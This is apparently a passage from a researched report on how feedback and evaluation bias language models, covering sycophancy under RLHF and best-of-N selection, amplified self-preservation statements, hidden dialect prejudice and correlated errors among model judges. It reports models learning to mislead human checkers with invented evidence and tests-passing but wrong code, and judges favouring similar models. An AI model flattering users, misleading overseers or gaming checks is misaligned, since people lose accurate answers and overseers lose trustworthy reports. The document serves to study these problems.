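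Because the weights are exponential, a few very high rewards can outweigh a difference in averages. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while nine corrections in ten earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. Agreement has the higher average reward, and at a strength of 0.5 it grows from 50% to 55% of answers. At a strength of 2 it shrinks to 15%, because the corrections that earn 3 become most of the answers. A few flattering answers with very high rewards could make agreement grow even if corrections had the higher average.

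A developer can estimate the change before training by sampling many answers from the starting model and scoring them with the reward model. The predicted share is the total weight of the answers that show the behaviour, divided by the total weight of all the answers. When optimisation is strong, a few top-scoring answers will have most of the weight, so the estimate needs a large sample. Shapira and colleagues assume perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

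### Picking the best of several answers

A reward model can also change a system's behaviour without any further training of the language model. In best-of-*N* selection, the language model writes *N* answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues prove that

new share − old share = *N* × Cov(*g*, *U*^(*N*−1)),

where *U* is the fraction of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question.

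The same gap of 0.2 between average scores can have very different effects because only the ranking matters here. If half of the answers agree and every one of them outscores every correction, the system returns a correction only when all *N* answers are corrections. With *N* = 4, agreement rises to 94%. But if the scores in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.2 apart, agreement reaches only about 59% even with *N* = 16.

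Selection also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Developers can reduce noise in the ratings by collecting more of them, but a finished reward model makes the same error every time it scores a given answer. If 16 answers are equally good and their scores differ only by error, the system will return the answer with the largest error in its favour. If the errors are normally distributed, that answer's score will be about 1.8 standard deviations too high on average. Reinforcement learning also makes overrated answers more common.

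### From the raters' bias to the reward

To determine whether the reward favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues compare pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. When it is positive, weak optimisation increases agreement.

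An error's overall win rate can wrongly predict whether training will make it more common. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% flatter so crudely that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09 because the crude answers lose so heavily. Very weak optimisation would therefore slightly reduce agreement. At a strength of 1, however, optimisation nearly eliminates the crude flattery and makes the plausible flattery more common, so agreement grows from 50% to 57%.

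If the Bradley–Terry model fits imperfectly, the theorem guarantees that agreeing answers receive higher reward on average only when the raters' preference for them is strong enough to outweigh the misfit. For example, suppose all the real and predicted preferences lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by two percentage points on average. The average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer must then exceed 0.22, which corresponds to a preference of roughly 55.5%.

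Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a rater who holds a misconception may reward the model for sharing it. They did not test this, but a developer could by having other people rate the same answers.

They did test how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's suggestion or challenge, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first, then scored the answers with three public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer at the start.

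The researchers then applied best-of-*N* selection to answers from a different model. As *N* grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on those where it had favoured correction. The measured gap predicted the direction of change, and on most prompts optimisation should have reduced sycophancy. A single figure for sycophancy would hide this split. The agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so differences in tone or length may explain part of the gap. One sample prompt asks for the model's favourite colour, which involves no false belief to correct.

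To stop agreement from growing, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections),

or zero if the result is negative. In the muscle example the penalty is 0.2, which exactly cancels the advantage. Of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model did, this correction gives the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. It leaves any sycophancy that was already there.

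The paper treats the penalty only theoretically, though it cites an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-*N* selection. Applying the penalty also requires someone to know which beliefs are false. If that person shares the raters' misconception, the penalty won't be applied where it is needed most.

### Biases that come with better writing

An unwanted behaviour can grow even if the raters dislike it, as long as it tends to appear in better answers. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) demonstrates this with a model built for the purpose. When a prompt contained the words "can you", about half of the model's answers were good and mentioned "AI", while the rest were worse and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 stood in for human raters and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. The best and worst answers to each prompt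 became a training pair.

In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human raters in a smaller check also mostly preferred the biased answers, by 36.1% to 1.3%. But when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The comparisons don't record why an answer won, and the reward model trained on them preferred the answer with "AI" in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs.

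Hahm and colleagues then optimised the model in three ways. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and DPO, which trains directly on the comparisons, both raised the share of answers mentioning "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. Best-of-16 selection raised it from 20% to 60%. In further tests, best-of-*N* selection also increased sexist claims, promotion of brands such as Nike, and statements favouring the model's own preservation.

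Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four outside reward models scored answers without "AI" higher when the answers were otherwise similar, yet best-of-*N* selection with each of them still increased the use of "AI". The covariance formula explains this increase, because among the answers this model wrote, those with "AI" were better and so earned higher rewards. The bias stopped growing when the researchers made the two kinds of answer about equally good, but with even a slight difference in quality it still rose from 11% to 33%.

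Raters here would pass a test that shows them two answers differing only in the suspect feature, so the test would give false reassurance. A developer also has to check whether the feature correlates with high reward among the model's own answers.

The contaminated comparisons could also affect other models. Hahm and colleagues used them to train reward models for two ordinary models that did not associate the word "AI" with quality. After PPO, use of the word rose from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in the other. In a separate test, contaminating 5% of a preference dataset was enough for best-of-*N* selection to amplify the bias.

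Three kinds of reward model designed to resist such problems either let the bias grow or limited the improvement in quality. With repeated rounds of collecting new comparisons and retraining, the bias grew much less by the fifth round, but quality also improved much less.

Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces links strong enough to matter. Milder links seem plausible. For example, if a model's most knowledgeable answers also tend to be its most confident, raters who reward knowledge will also reward confidence.

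### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) provided the most direct evidence that RLHF teaches models to fool people, but its experiment has since drawn serious criticism.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the programming task, it wrote code to solve a problem. The researchers hired 35 people to check the reading answers against the passage, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to check the programs, which they could run, with ten minutes for each. The checkers judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The correct verdicts for the reading task came from people who had no time limit, and those for the programs came from a much larger set of tests.

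After RLHF, the checkers approved more answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often checkers approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
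| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow but passed the few tests that checkers typically wrote. In one case, its program passed all the checker's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, yet the checker easily caught its mistake. Checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

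In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original study's code. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore seldom find the right answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could score arguments only on whether they sounded good.

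Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full passages to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF; in the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%. When they kept the other changes but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy barely rose above guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward increased. The original result therefore depended on more than the shortened passages.

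They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people approved wrong answers more often after this particular training. But they are weak evidence that RLHF does the same when the models have the information they need. The experiment is better evidence of what can happen when a reward model can't check the facts, as is also the case when raters share a blind spot. To test a particular model, a developer can collect its wrong answers to the same questions from before and after training, and compare how often checkers approve them.

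## Testing the trained model and tracing its biases to their source

Joe Collier had the St George's program score the same application twice, first as a Caucasian man's and then as a non-Caucasian woman's. Researchers call two inputs or answers a counterfactual pair when they differ only in one feature that should not affect the verdict. The program gave the two versions different scores, so at least one score was wrong, whatever the application deserved.

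The same test works on a reward model, a model judge or a finished chatbot. It can show that a model has a bias, but not where the bias came from. To trace the bias to the evaluators, a developer also has to measure it at earlier stages of training and change those stages one at a time.

### Building a counterfactual pair

The features that predicted raters' choices in the raw feedback are good candidates for testing, as are the behaviours that training is likely to amplify. The two items in each pair should differ in only one of these. Collier changed sex and race together, so his result couldn't show how much each one mattered.

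Replacing a surname on a form changes nothing else, but a language model asked to add jargon to an answer may also correct a mistake, drop a caveat or leave traces of its own style. RATE reduces this problem by having the model add the jargon, then rewrite the result to remove it. The developer compares these two versions instead of using the original, so that both have been through the same rewriter. A rewrite can still change a fact, which makes the comparison invalid, so someone has to read a sample of the pairs.

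Carelessly made test pairs can give misleading results. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 17 reward models penalise African American English. When fixed rules translated standard English answers into the dialect, all 17 models scored the standard versions higher on average. On 2,365 pairs in which people had produced both versions, only six did. The other 11 scored the dialect versions higher, two of them by a negligible amount. Some of the apparent bias in the first test may have been a reaction to unnatural text, since speakers of the dialect rated the output of one set of rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs also lacked a user's question, which may have affected the scores.

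Once the pairs are sound, the developer counts how often the verdict changes. Some verdicts will change for no good reason, so the test also needs control pairs that differ only in wording that shouldn't affect the verdict. If 12% of verdicts change in the control pairs and 30% change with the surname, the surname is affecting the verdicts. When a judge sees both answers together, each pair should appear in both orders.

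Averages can also mislead. If a change of dialect raises a model's score by two points in half of the pairs and lowers it by two in the other half, the average change is zero, although every score changed. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the average size of the gap as well as its direction. But random variation also produces gaps, so their size means little without a control.

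Finally, when a verdict changes, the developer can't tell which of the two verdicts was wrong without something to compare them with. For a feature such as list formatting, the change may even be justified, because a list can be easier to read.

### Comparing preference models with people

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared models' verdicts with people's on five features: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, the researchers used RATE to build 100 pairs of answers, which GPT-4o wrote and rewrote. The questions for the length, structure and jargon pairs came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions stated an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

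Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, all three were researchers on the paper, because the questions often needed expertise. The researchers then tested four open reward models, all trained on a collection of comparisons called Skywork, and three model judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They measured skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, the share in which the model and the majority of people choose differently. A model can match people on skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, if the model and the majority each choose the longer answer in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, both have a skew of 50% and the miscalibration is 100%.

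The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs across all five features, and in more than half for jargon and vagueness. If the models and people had chosen independently at their own rates, they would have disagreed about jargon roughly 49% of the time, so the models' choices on those pairs were no better than chance at predicting people's.

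The reward models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but people preferred it about as often. The model judges did worse than the reward models on sycophancy, choosing the more agreeable answer in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half.

### Whether the labels explain the skew

Bharadwaj and colleagues next examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of the two answers was structured as a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models could learn these biases from the labels. On the counterfactual pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with the reward models' preferences.

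When two answers differed only in their use of jargon, people rejected the jargon nearly four-fifths of the time, so the reward models may have learned a preference that their raters never had. In ordinary answers, technical terms often accompany expert knowledge, and a reward model can learn to reward the terms themselves. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the people who judged the pairs were not the original raters, who may have liked jargon to a degree that the reward models then exaggerated.

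Structure is different because the labels, the people in the experiment and the reward models all favoured it. If lists are often worse than prose, the models share people's error, and the models' low miscalibration of 12.6% makes that error look like a success.

### Correcting the training data

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues took comparisons in which neither answer had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, then trained the reward model on the new pair, with the preferred answer still marked as better. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the models' preferences noticeably. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models pick the better answer,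 hardly changed.

The averages hide large differences between features. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for miscalibration.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
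| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. For sycophancy and structure, the correction may have made agreement with people slightly worse. Before the correction, the reward models chose sycophantic answers less often than people did, and structured answers about as often, so there was no excess to remove, which is why a developer should measure a bias before training against it.

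The same language model wrote the training pairs and the test pairs, so the gains may partly reflect that model's way of adding jargon or vagueness. The experiment also covered only single questions in English. In the paper's appendix, the instruction given for removing list structure is actually one for removing agreeable language. This is probably a slip in the appendix, but if the researchers used that instruction, their structure pairs didn't properly isolate structure.

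### Comparing reward models with right answers

Questions with known answers can expose a bias that people share. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to test five reward models, four among the strongest available and one older.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a concise correct answer, a padded correct answer and an incorrect answer. A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often whether or not it is padded. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, by contrast, sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the usual preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

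To test for overconfidence, Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers. When the correct answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over an incorrect one fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the unhedged one.

To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a user's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, and one of the strong models did so in 58%.

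The models were also sensitive to the order of answers, and their scores depended on which language model's style an answer resembled. The effect of style was small on average, with correlations of about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some styles.

### Which biases a simple correction can remove

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases without retraining. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, **h**, before converting it to a score. The researchers averaged the lists for padded answers and subtracted the average for concise ones. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction **p** that roughly represents padding. Before scoring a new answer, they subtracted the part of its list that lay along this direction:

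**h** − α(**p** · **h**)**p**.

With α = 1, the correction removes that part entirely.

It reduced the length bias in the mathematics test and the penalty for hedging, and it reduced position bias in three of the five models. When all the corrections were applied together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The right strength of correction varied between models. In one experiment, researchers measured how strongly a reward model's preference for high-confidence statements correlated with whether it answered the question correctly. Full correction roughly doubled this correlation in one model, from 0.18 to 0.39, but reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, because the direction also carried useful information. Evaluators need known correct answers to tell whether correction has helped or hurt.

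The correction couldn't reduce sycophantic agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss. This makes sense if the model represents both kinds of agreement in much the same way. Sensitivity to a model's style also looked too mixed up with content for a single direction to represent.

### Finding the stage where a bias enters

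Suppose a finished chatbot favours confident answers with wrong dates. The developer can run the same counterfactual pairs at four points:

- in the starting model, by comparing the probabilities it gives the two answers;
- in the labels, by asking the raters to judge the pairs;
- in the reward model, by comparing its scores;
- in the final model, by comparing its answers.

If the starting model already favours the confident answers as strongly as the final one does, the feedback may have failed to remove the bias rather than created it. If the reward model shows this preference but the raters don't, the developer should suspect that the reward model misread a correlation, as with jargon, or got the preference from the model it was built on. If the bias first appears in the labels and then in everything trained on them, it is much more likely to have come from the evaluators.

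This sequence is suggestive, but an experiment gives stronger evidence. The developer trains reward models from two starting models on two sets of labels, keeping all other settings the same. The numbers in this invented example show how often each reward model prefers the confident wrong answer.

| | Ordinary raters' labels | Labels checked against sources |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model A | 70% | 52% |
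| Starting model B | 66% | 48% |

Changing the labels moves the result by 18 points and changing the starting model moves it by four, so most of the difference comes from the labels. If these numbers were reversed, hiring new raters would have done little good. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes a similar design for cognitive biases, in which researchers swap instruction data between starting models to see whether the biases come from the data or the model.

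Training also involves chance, such as the random numbers that set a model's initial state. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten small models that differed only in their random seed. Overall scores on one stereotype benchmark varied by 3.9 percentage points, but scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4. An 18-point difference between two single runs could therefore be due to chance, so the developer should repeat each combination with several seeds.

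Some open models come with saved copies from every stage of training, which makes tracing easier. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, used the OLMo 3 family to trace a preference for harmless requests. In the test, a user says that a coin flip will decide between two requests, one harmless and one harmful, and the text stops just before the result. A neutral model should predict heads and tails equally often. Nguyen varied the order of the requests and the side of the coin assigned to each, so that a preference for "heads" or for the first request would cancel out.

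In one version of the model, the prediction stayed neutral after training on example answers, then tilted sharply towards the harmless task after preference training. Another version went through the same stages without developing the tilt, but its preference training used rankings of reasoning quality instead of rankings of chat answers. This suggests that the tilt came from the content of the preference data rather than from preference training itself, though the two versions may have differed in other ways too.

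### When the evaluators are not the source

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models carry preferences from the language models they are built on, as well as from the raters.

Researchers studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier comparison had covered two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model ranked variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based one ranked variants of "Freedom" highest. The larger study found a similar split across 54 versions of the questions. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement,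 and Gemma-based models to words about relationships.

The researchers traced the split backwards. It was present in the versions of Llama and Gemma that had learned to follow instructions, and in the versions that had only learned to predict text. To find the words on which two language models differ most, they used the relationship between rewards and probabilities that underlies RLHF. If training turns one model into another, the log of the ratio between their probabilities for a word acts like the reward for it. Very rare words can have huge ratios that make no practical difference, so Christian and colleagues weighted the log ratio by the word's average probability:

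½(*p* + *q*) × log(*q*/*p*).

If a word's probability is 10% in the first model (*p*) and 40% in the second (*q*), its score is about 0.35. A junk word whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a much larger ratio of *q* to *p*, but scores almost zero. On this measure, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons of a Gemma model with a Llama model.

For a controlled test, they trained new reward models from one small Llama and one small Gemma model, with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed early in training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it stabilised without closing. In other runs, overcoming the gap seemed to take around 100,000 comparisons or more, and the source of the comparisons made little difference. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, remained distinct even after 100,000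 comparisons. Another developer's pair still had a striking gap after more than 630,000, perhaps because that developer's training method deliberately preserved the original model's abilities.

Preferring love to freedom isn't an error, and one-word answers are a narrow test. But when two reward models trained on the same labels differ, the labels can't explain the difference. A developer who saw only the Llama-based model might have blamed individualistic raters and replaced them, with little effect.

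A model can also learn social stereotypes before anyone rates its outputs. Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in more than 780 copies of models saved at different points in training. Their main benchmarks pair a stereotyped sentence with one that reverses the stereotype, and test which one the model assigns a higher probability. In one OLMo 2 model, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in roughly the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was learning basic language skills, and then stayed roughly level through all later stages. The preference was also stronger for words that appeared together more often in the training text.

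Removing suspect text didn't reliably help. Leaving out Reddit text brought gender scores closer to neutral on two benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. Most of the models were small, and the probability a model assigns to a sentence is only indirect evidence of how a chatbot will treat someone. Still, a developer who finds a stereotype in a finished model should test the starting model before concluding that the feedback caused it.

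### Dialect prejudice before and after human feedback

The best-known case of a bias that survived human feedback concerns dialect. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted an old method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge the same message spoken in two ways. They gave language models tweets in African American English and standard English, some of them matched in meaning. One matched pair contained "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". The models then predicted what sort of person would say each tweet, although the text never mentioned race.

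The 12 models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, associated African American English with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", and with less prestigious jobs. In invented murder trials where the defendant's statement was the only evidence, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the statement was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained with it. They rated the adjectives that the models associated with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the question named African Americans, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated race, the averages were −1.15 and −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

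According to the researchers, this happens because people recognise open racism, so developers filter it out of the data, train against it and test for it, but few people recognise prejudice against a dialect. Common feedback datasets contained no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of both dialects alike, and the usual tests didn't cover this prejudice either.

The two GPT models may have differed in more than human feedback, so comparing them didn't isolate its effect. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test by doing the preference training themselves. They used three methods on Llama 3 8B and repeated one on a second model, Mistral. They also tried longer training, other preference datasets and comparisons translated into African American English. The hidden associations kept the same overall pattern throughout. The open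 ones changed more, but the researchers had few racial terms for measuring them.

Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very unfavourable and very favourable traits. But when the tweets weren't matched in meaning, almost every model linked the dialect with less prestigious jobs.

### Repeating the dialect test on newer models

Kondapally and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 on Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. Each model rated 2,019 matched pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three still rated the standard English versions better on nearly every trait, with the largest gaps for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. Most gaps were small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time. They usually grew when a model saw both versions together, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. Using a model to rank job applicants is closer to the side-by-side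 test, so an evaluation that scores applicants one at a time could underestimate the problem.

Telling the models which dialect each tweet used often made the side-by-side gap larger. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 study, but that study's open questions named a racial group, whereas theirs named a dialect. Developers may have trained models to avoid insulting African Americans without teaching them that African American English isn't inferior.

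Attempts to remove the bias have had mixed results. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard one. When tweets were rated separately, this training narrowed the gap for some traits but widened it for others, including intelligence. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports that instructions to reason step by step reduced dialect bias in Claude Haiku and Phi-4 Mini but increased it in Llama 3.2. These repeats show that the bias persisted in later models than those in the original study, but they don't establish that every current model has it, because none included a leading model of late 2026.

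### How removing visible bias can hide the rest

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training and found an even wider split between open and hidden bias. In the open test, the model said how far it agreed that "black" is related to, say, a revolver and "white" to a wallet. Biased answers fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. In the indirect test, the model matched the words itself. It linked "black" with the negative option 64.1% of the time before post-training and 91.4% after, while an unbiased model would do so about half the time.

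Sun and colleagues suggest that the trained model processes an ambiguous "black" as a colour, so whatever it learned about avoiding racism doesn't take effect. When they strengthened the racial meaning in a smaller Llama 3 model's internal activity, biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But if the model does process the word as a colour, some of those matches may reflect the colour's old associations with darkness and evil more than prejudice against people. With names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the trained model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the two tests measure different things more strongly than the claim that post-training made the model more racist.

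The dialect studies provide firmer evidence of concealment. The models were already prejudiced against speakers of African American English before preference training, so raters don't seem to have taught them this. On the laundering charge, the evidence supports the claim that evaluations missed the bias more than the claim that models absorbed it from raters. Feedback removed the statements that raters would notice, and developers' tests looked for the same kind of statement, so scores improved even though these speakers were no better off.

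A developer can look for this by running a direct and an indirect test on both the starting and final models. If open hostility falls by 80% but the gap between dialects stays the same, training has changed how the model talks about a group without changing how it treats that group's members. The indirect test has to stay out of the training data.

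## Checking whether a second evaluator makes the same mistakes

Tests like these produce more answers than people can read, so developers often have model judges grade them. Developers can add a second judge or a panel and trust the verdicts on which the judges agree, but this helps little if the judges make the same mistakes. Since developers can't tell that from the scores alone, they first have to measure how much the judges' errors overlap, preferably on items with correct answers from an outside reference.

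### Counting effective votes

Suppose two judges each misjudge 30 of 100 items. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about nine items, because 30% of 30 is nine. If both are in fact wrong on 17, the correlation between their errors is

φ = (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.38.

The numerator is the excess overlap, and the denominator is the largest excess possible for two judges with that error rate. Here φ would be 0 if the overlap were no larger than chance and 1 if the judges erred on exactly the same items.

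For a panel of *k* judges, let φ be the average correlation over all pairs. Then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

A panel's effective number of judges is the number of judges with uncorrelated errors whose average would be as noisy as the panel's. If each judge's error has variance σ², averaging *k* judges with uncorrelated errors reduces the variance to σ²/*k*. If the errors of any two judges have correlation φ, the variance of the average is 1 + (*k* − 1)φ times larger.

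*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one most of 100 people had given. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. A panel of five of the nine models had 1.96 on average. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

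The majority verdict of the nine-model panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas independent judges would almost never make a unanimous mistake.

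Some of this overlap might come from items that are hard for everyone. To check, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree, and the average correlation fell to 0.06. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since an item can be easy for people and hard for every language model. But in that case, a developer using these judges would still face a shared blind spot.

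Rewording the instructions or listing the possible answers in reverse order still left the panel with about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94. Among more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, the reliable ones recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, even when they could use correct answers to weight the judges.

These numbers apply to one panel, which contains none of the leading models of late 2026, so developers have to calculate their own. Kohli's estimate became stable at about 200 to 300 items. It makes sense to calculate effective votes separately for each important kind of item, because two judges can make unrelated errors on arithmetic and nearly identical ones on medical advice.

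### Whether people make more independent mistakes

Kohli also estimated effective votes for people on three tests. Two use sentence pairs, and in the third, people choose the more plausible of two explanations.

| Test | Nine models | Ten simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 2.18 | 5.79 |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 2.35 | 4.78 |
| Choosing an explanation | 2.48 | 4.03 |

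Kohli's comparison is too weak to show that the problem is specific to language models, although Kohli takes the gap to suggest that it is. Kohli drew ten labels for each item from the pooled annotations and treated the annotators as interchangeable, rather than following a real panel of ten people. Ten raters with the same training might be more alike than ten drawn at random.

The answer key is a bigger problem because it comes from the same people. If 70 of the 100 annotators share a mistake, the key records it as the right answer and counts the 30 who avoided it as wrong. The most common human verdict therefore never counts as an error, while all nine models can be wrong together, as they were on 51 of the first 1,000 sentence pairs. A fair comparison would follow the same people from item to item and check their answers against an outside reference.

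The low figure for the models doesn't depend on this key. On RewardBench, which has fixed correct choices, the same nine models had 1.99 effective votes.

### How similar models grade one another

The correlation φ treats any two wrong answers as a shared error, even if the answers differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure for multiple-choice questions that separates the two cases. It is

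similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

This resembles Cohen's kappa, but the expected agreement depends on how accurate the models are, so two good models don't look alike merely because both are usually right. For two unrelated models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂ on questions with *m* options, the expected agreement is

*a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*m* − 1).

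Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is 0.28. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so it can distinguish a near tie between options from a confident answer.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions were similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions (51% to 41%). The correlation between similarity and score, controlling for the judged model's accuracy, ranged from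 0.35 to 0.65. Choosing a judge that isn't among the models being tested therefore doesn't remove favouritism.

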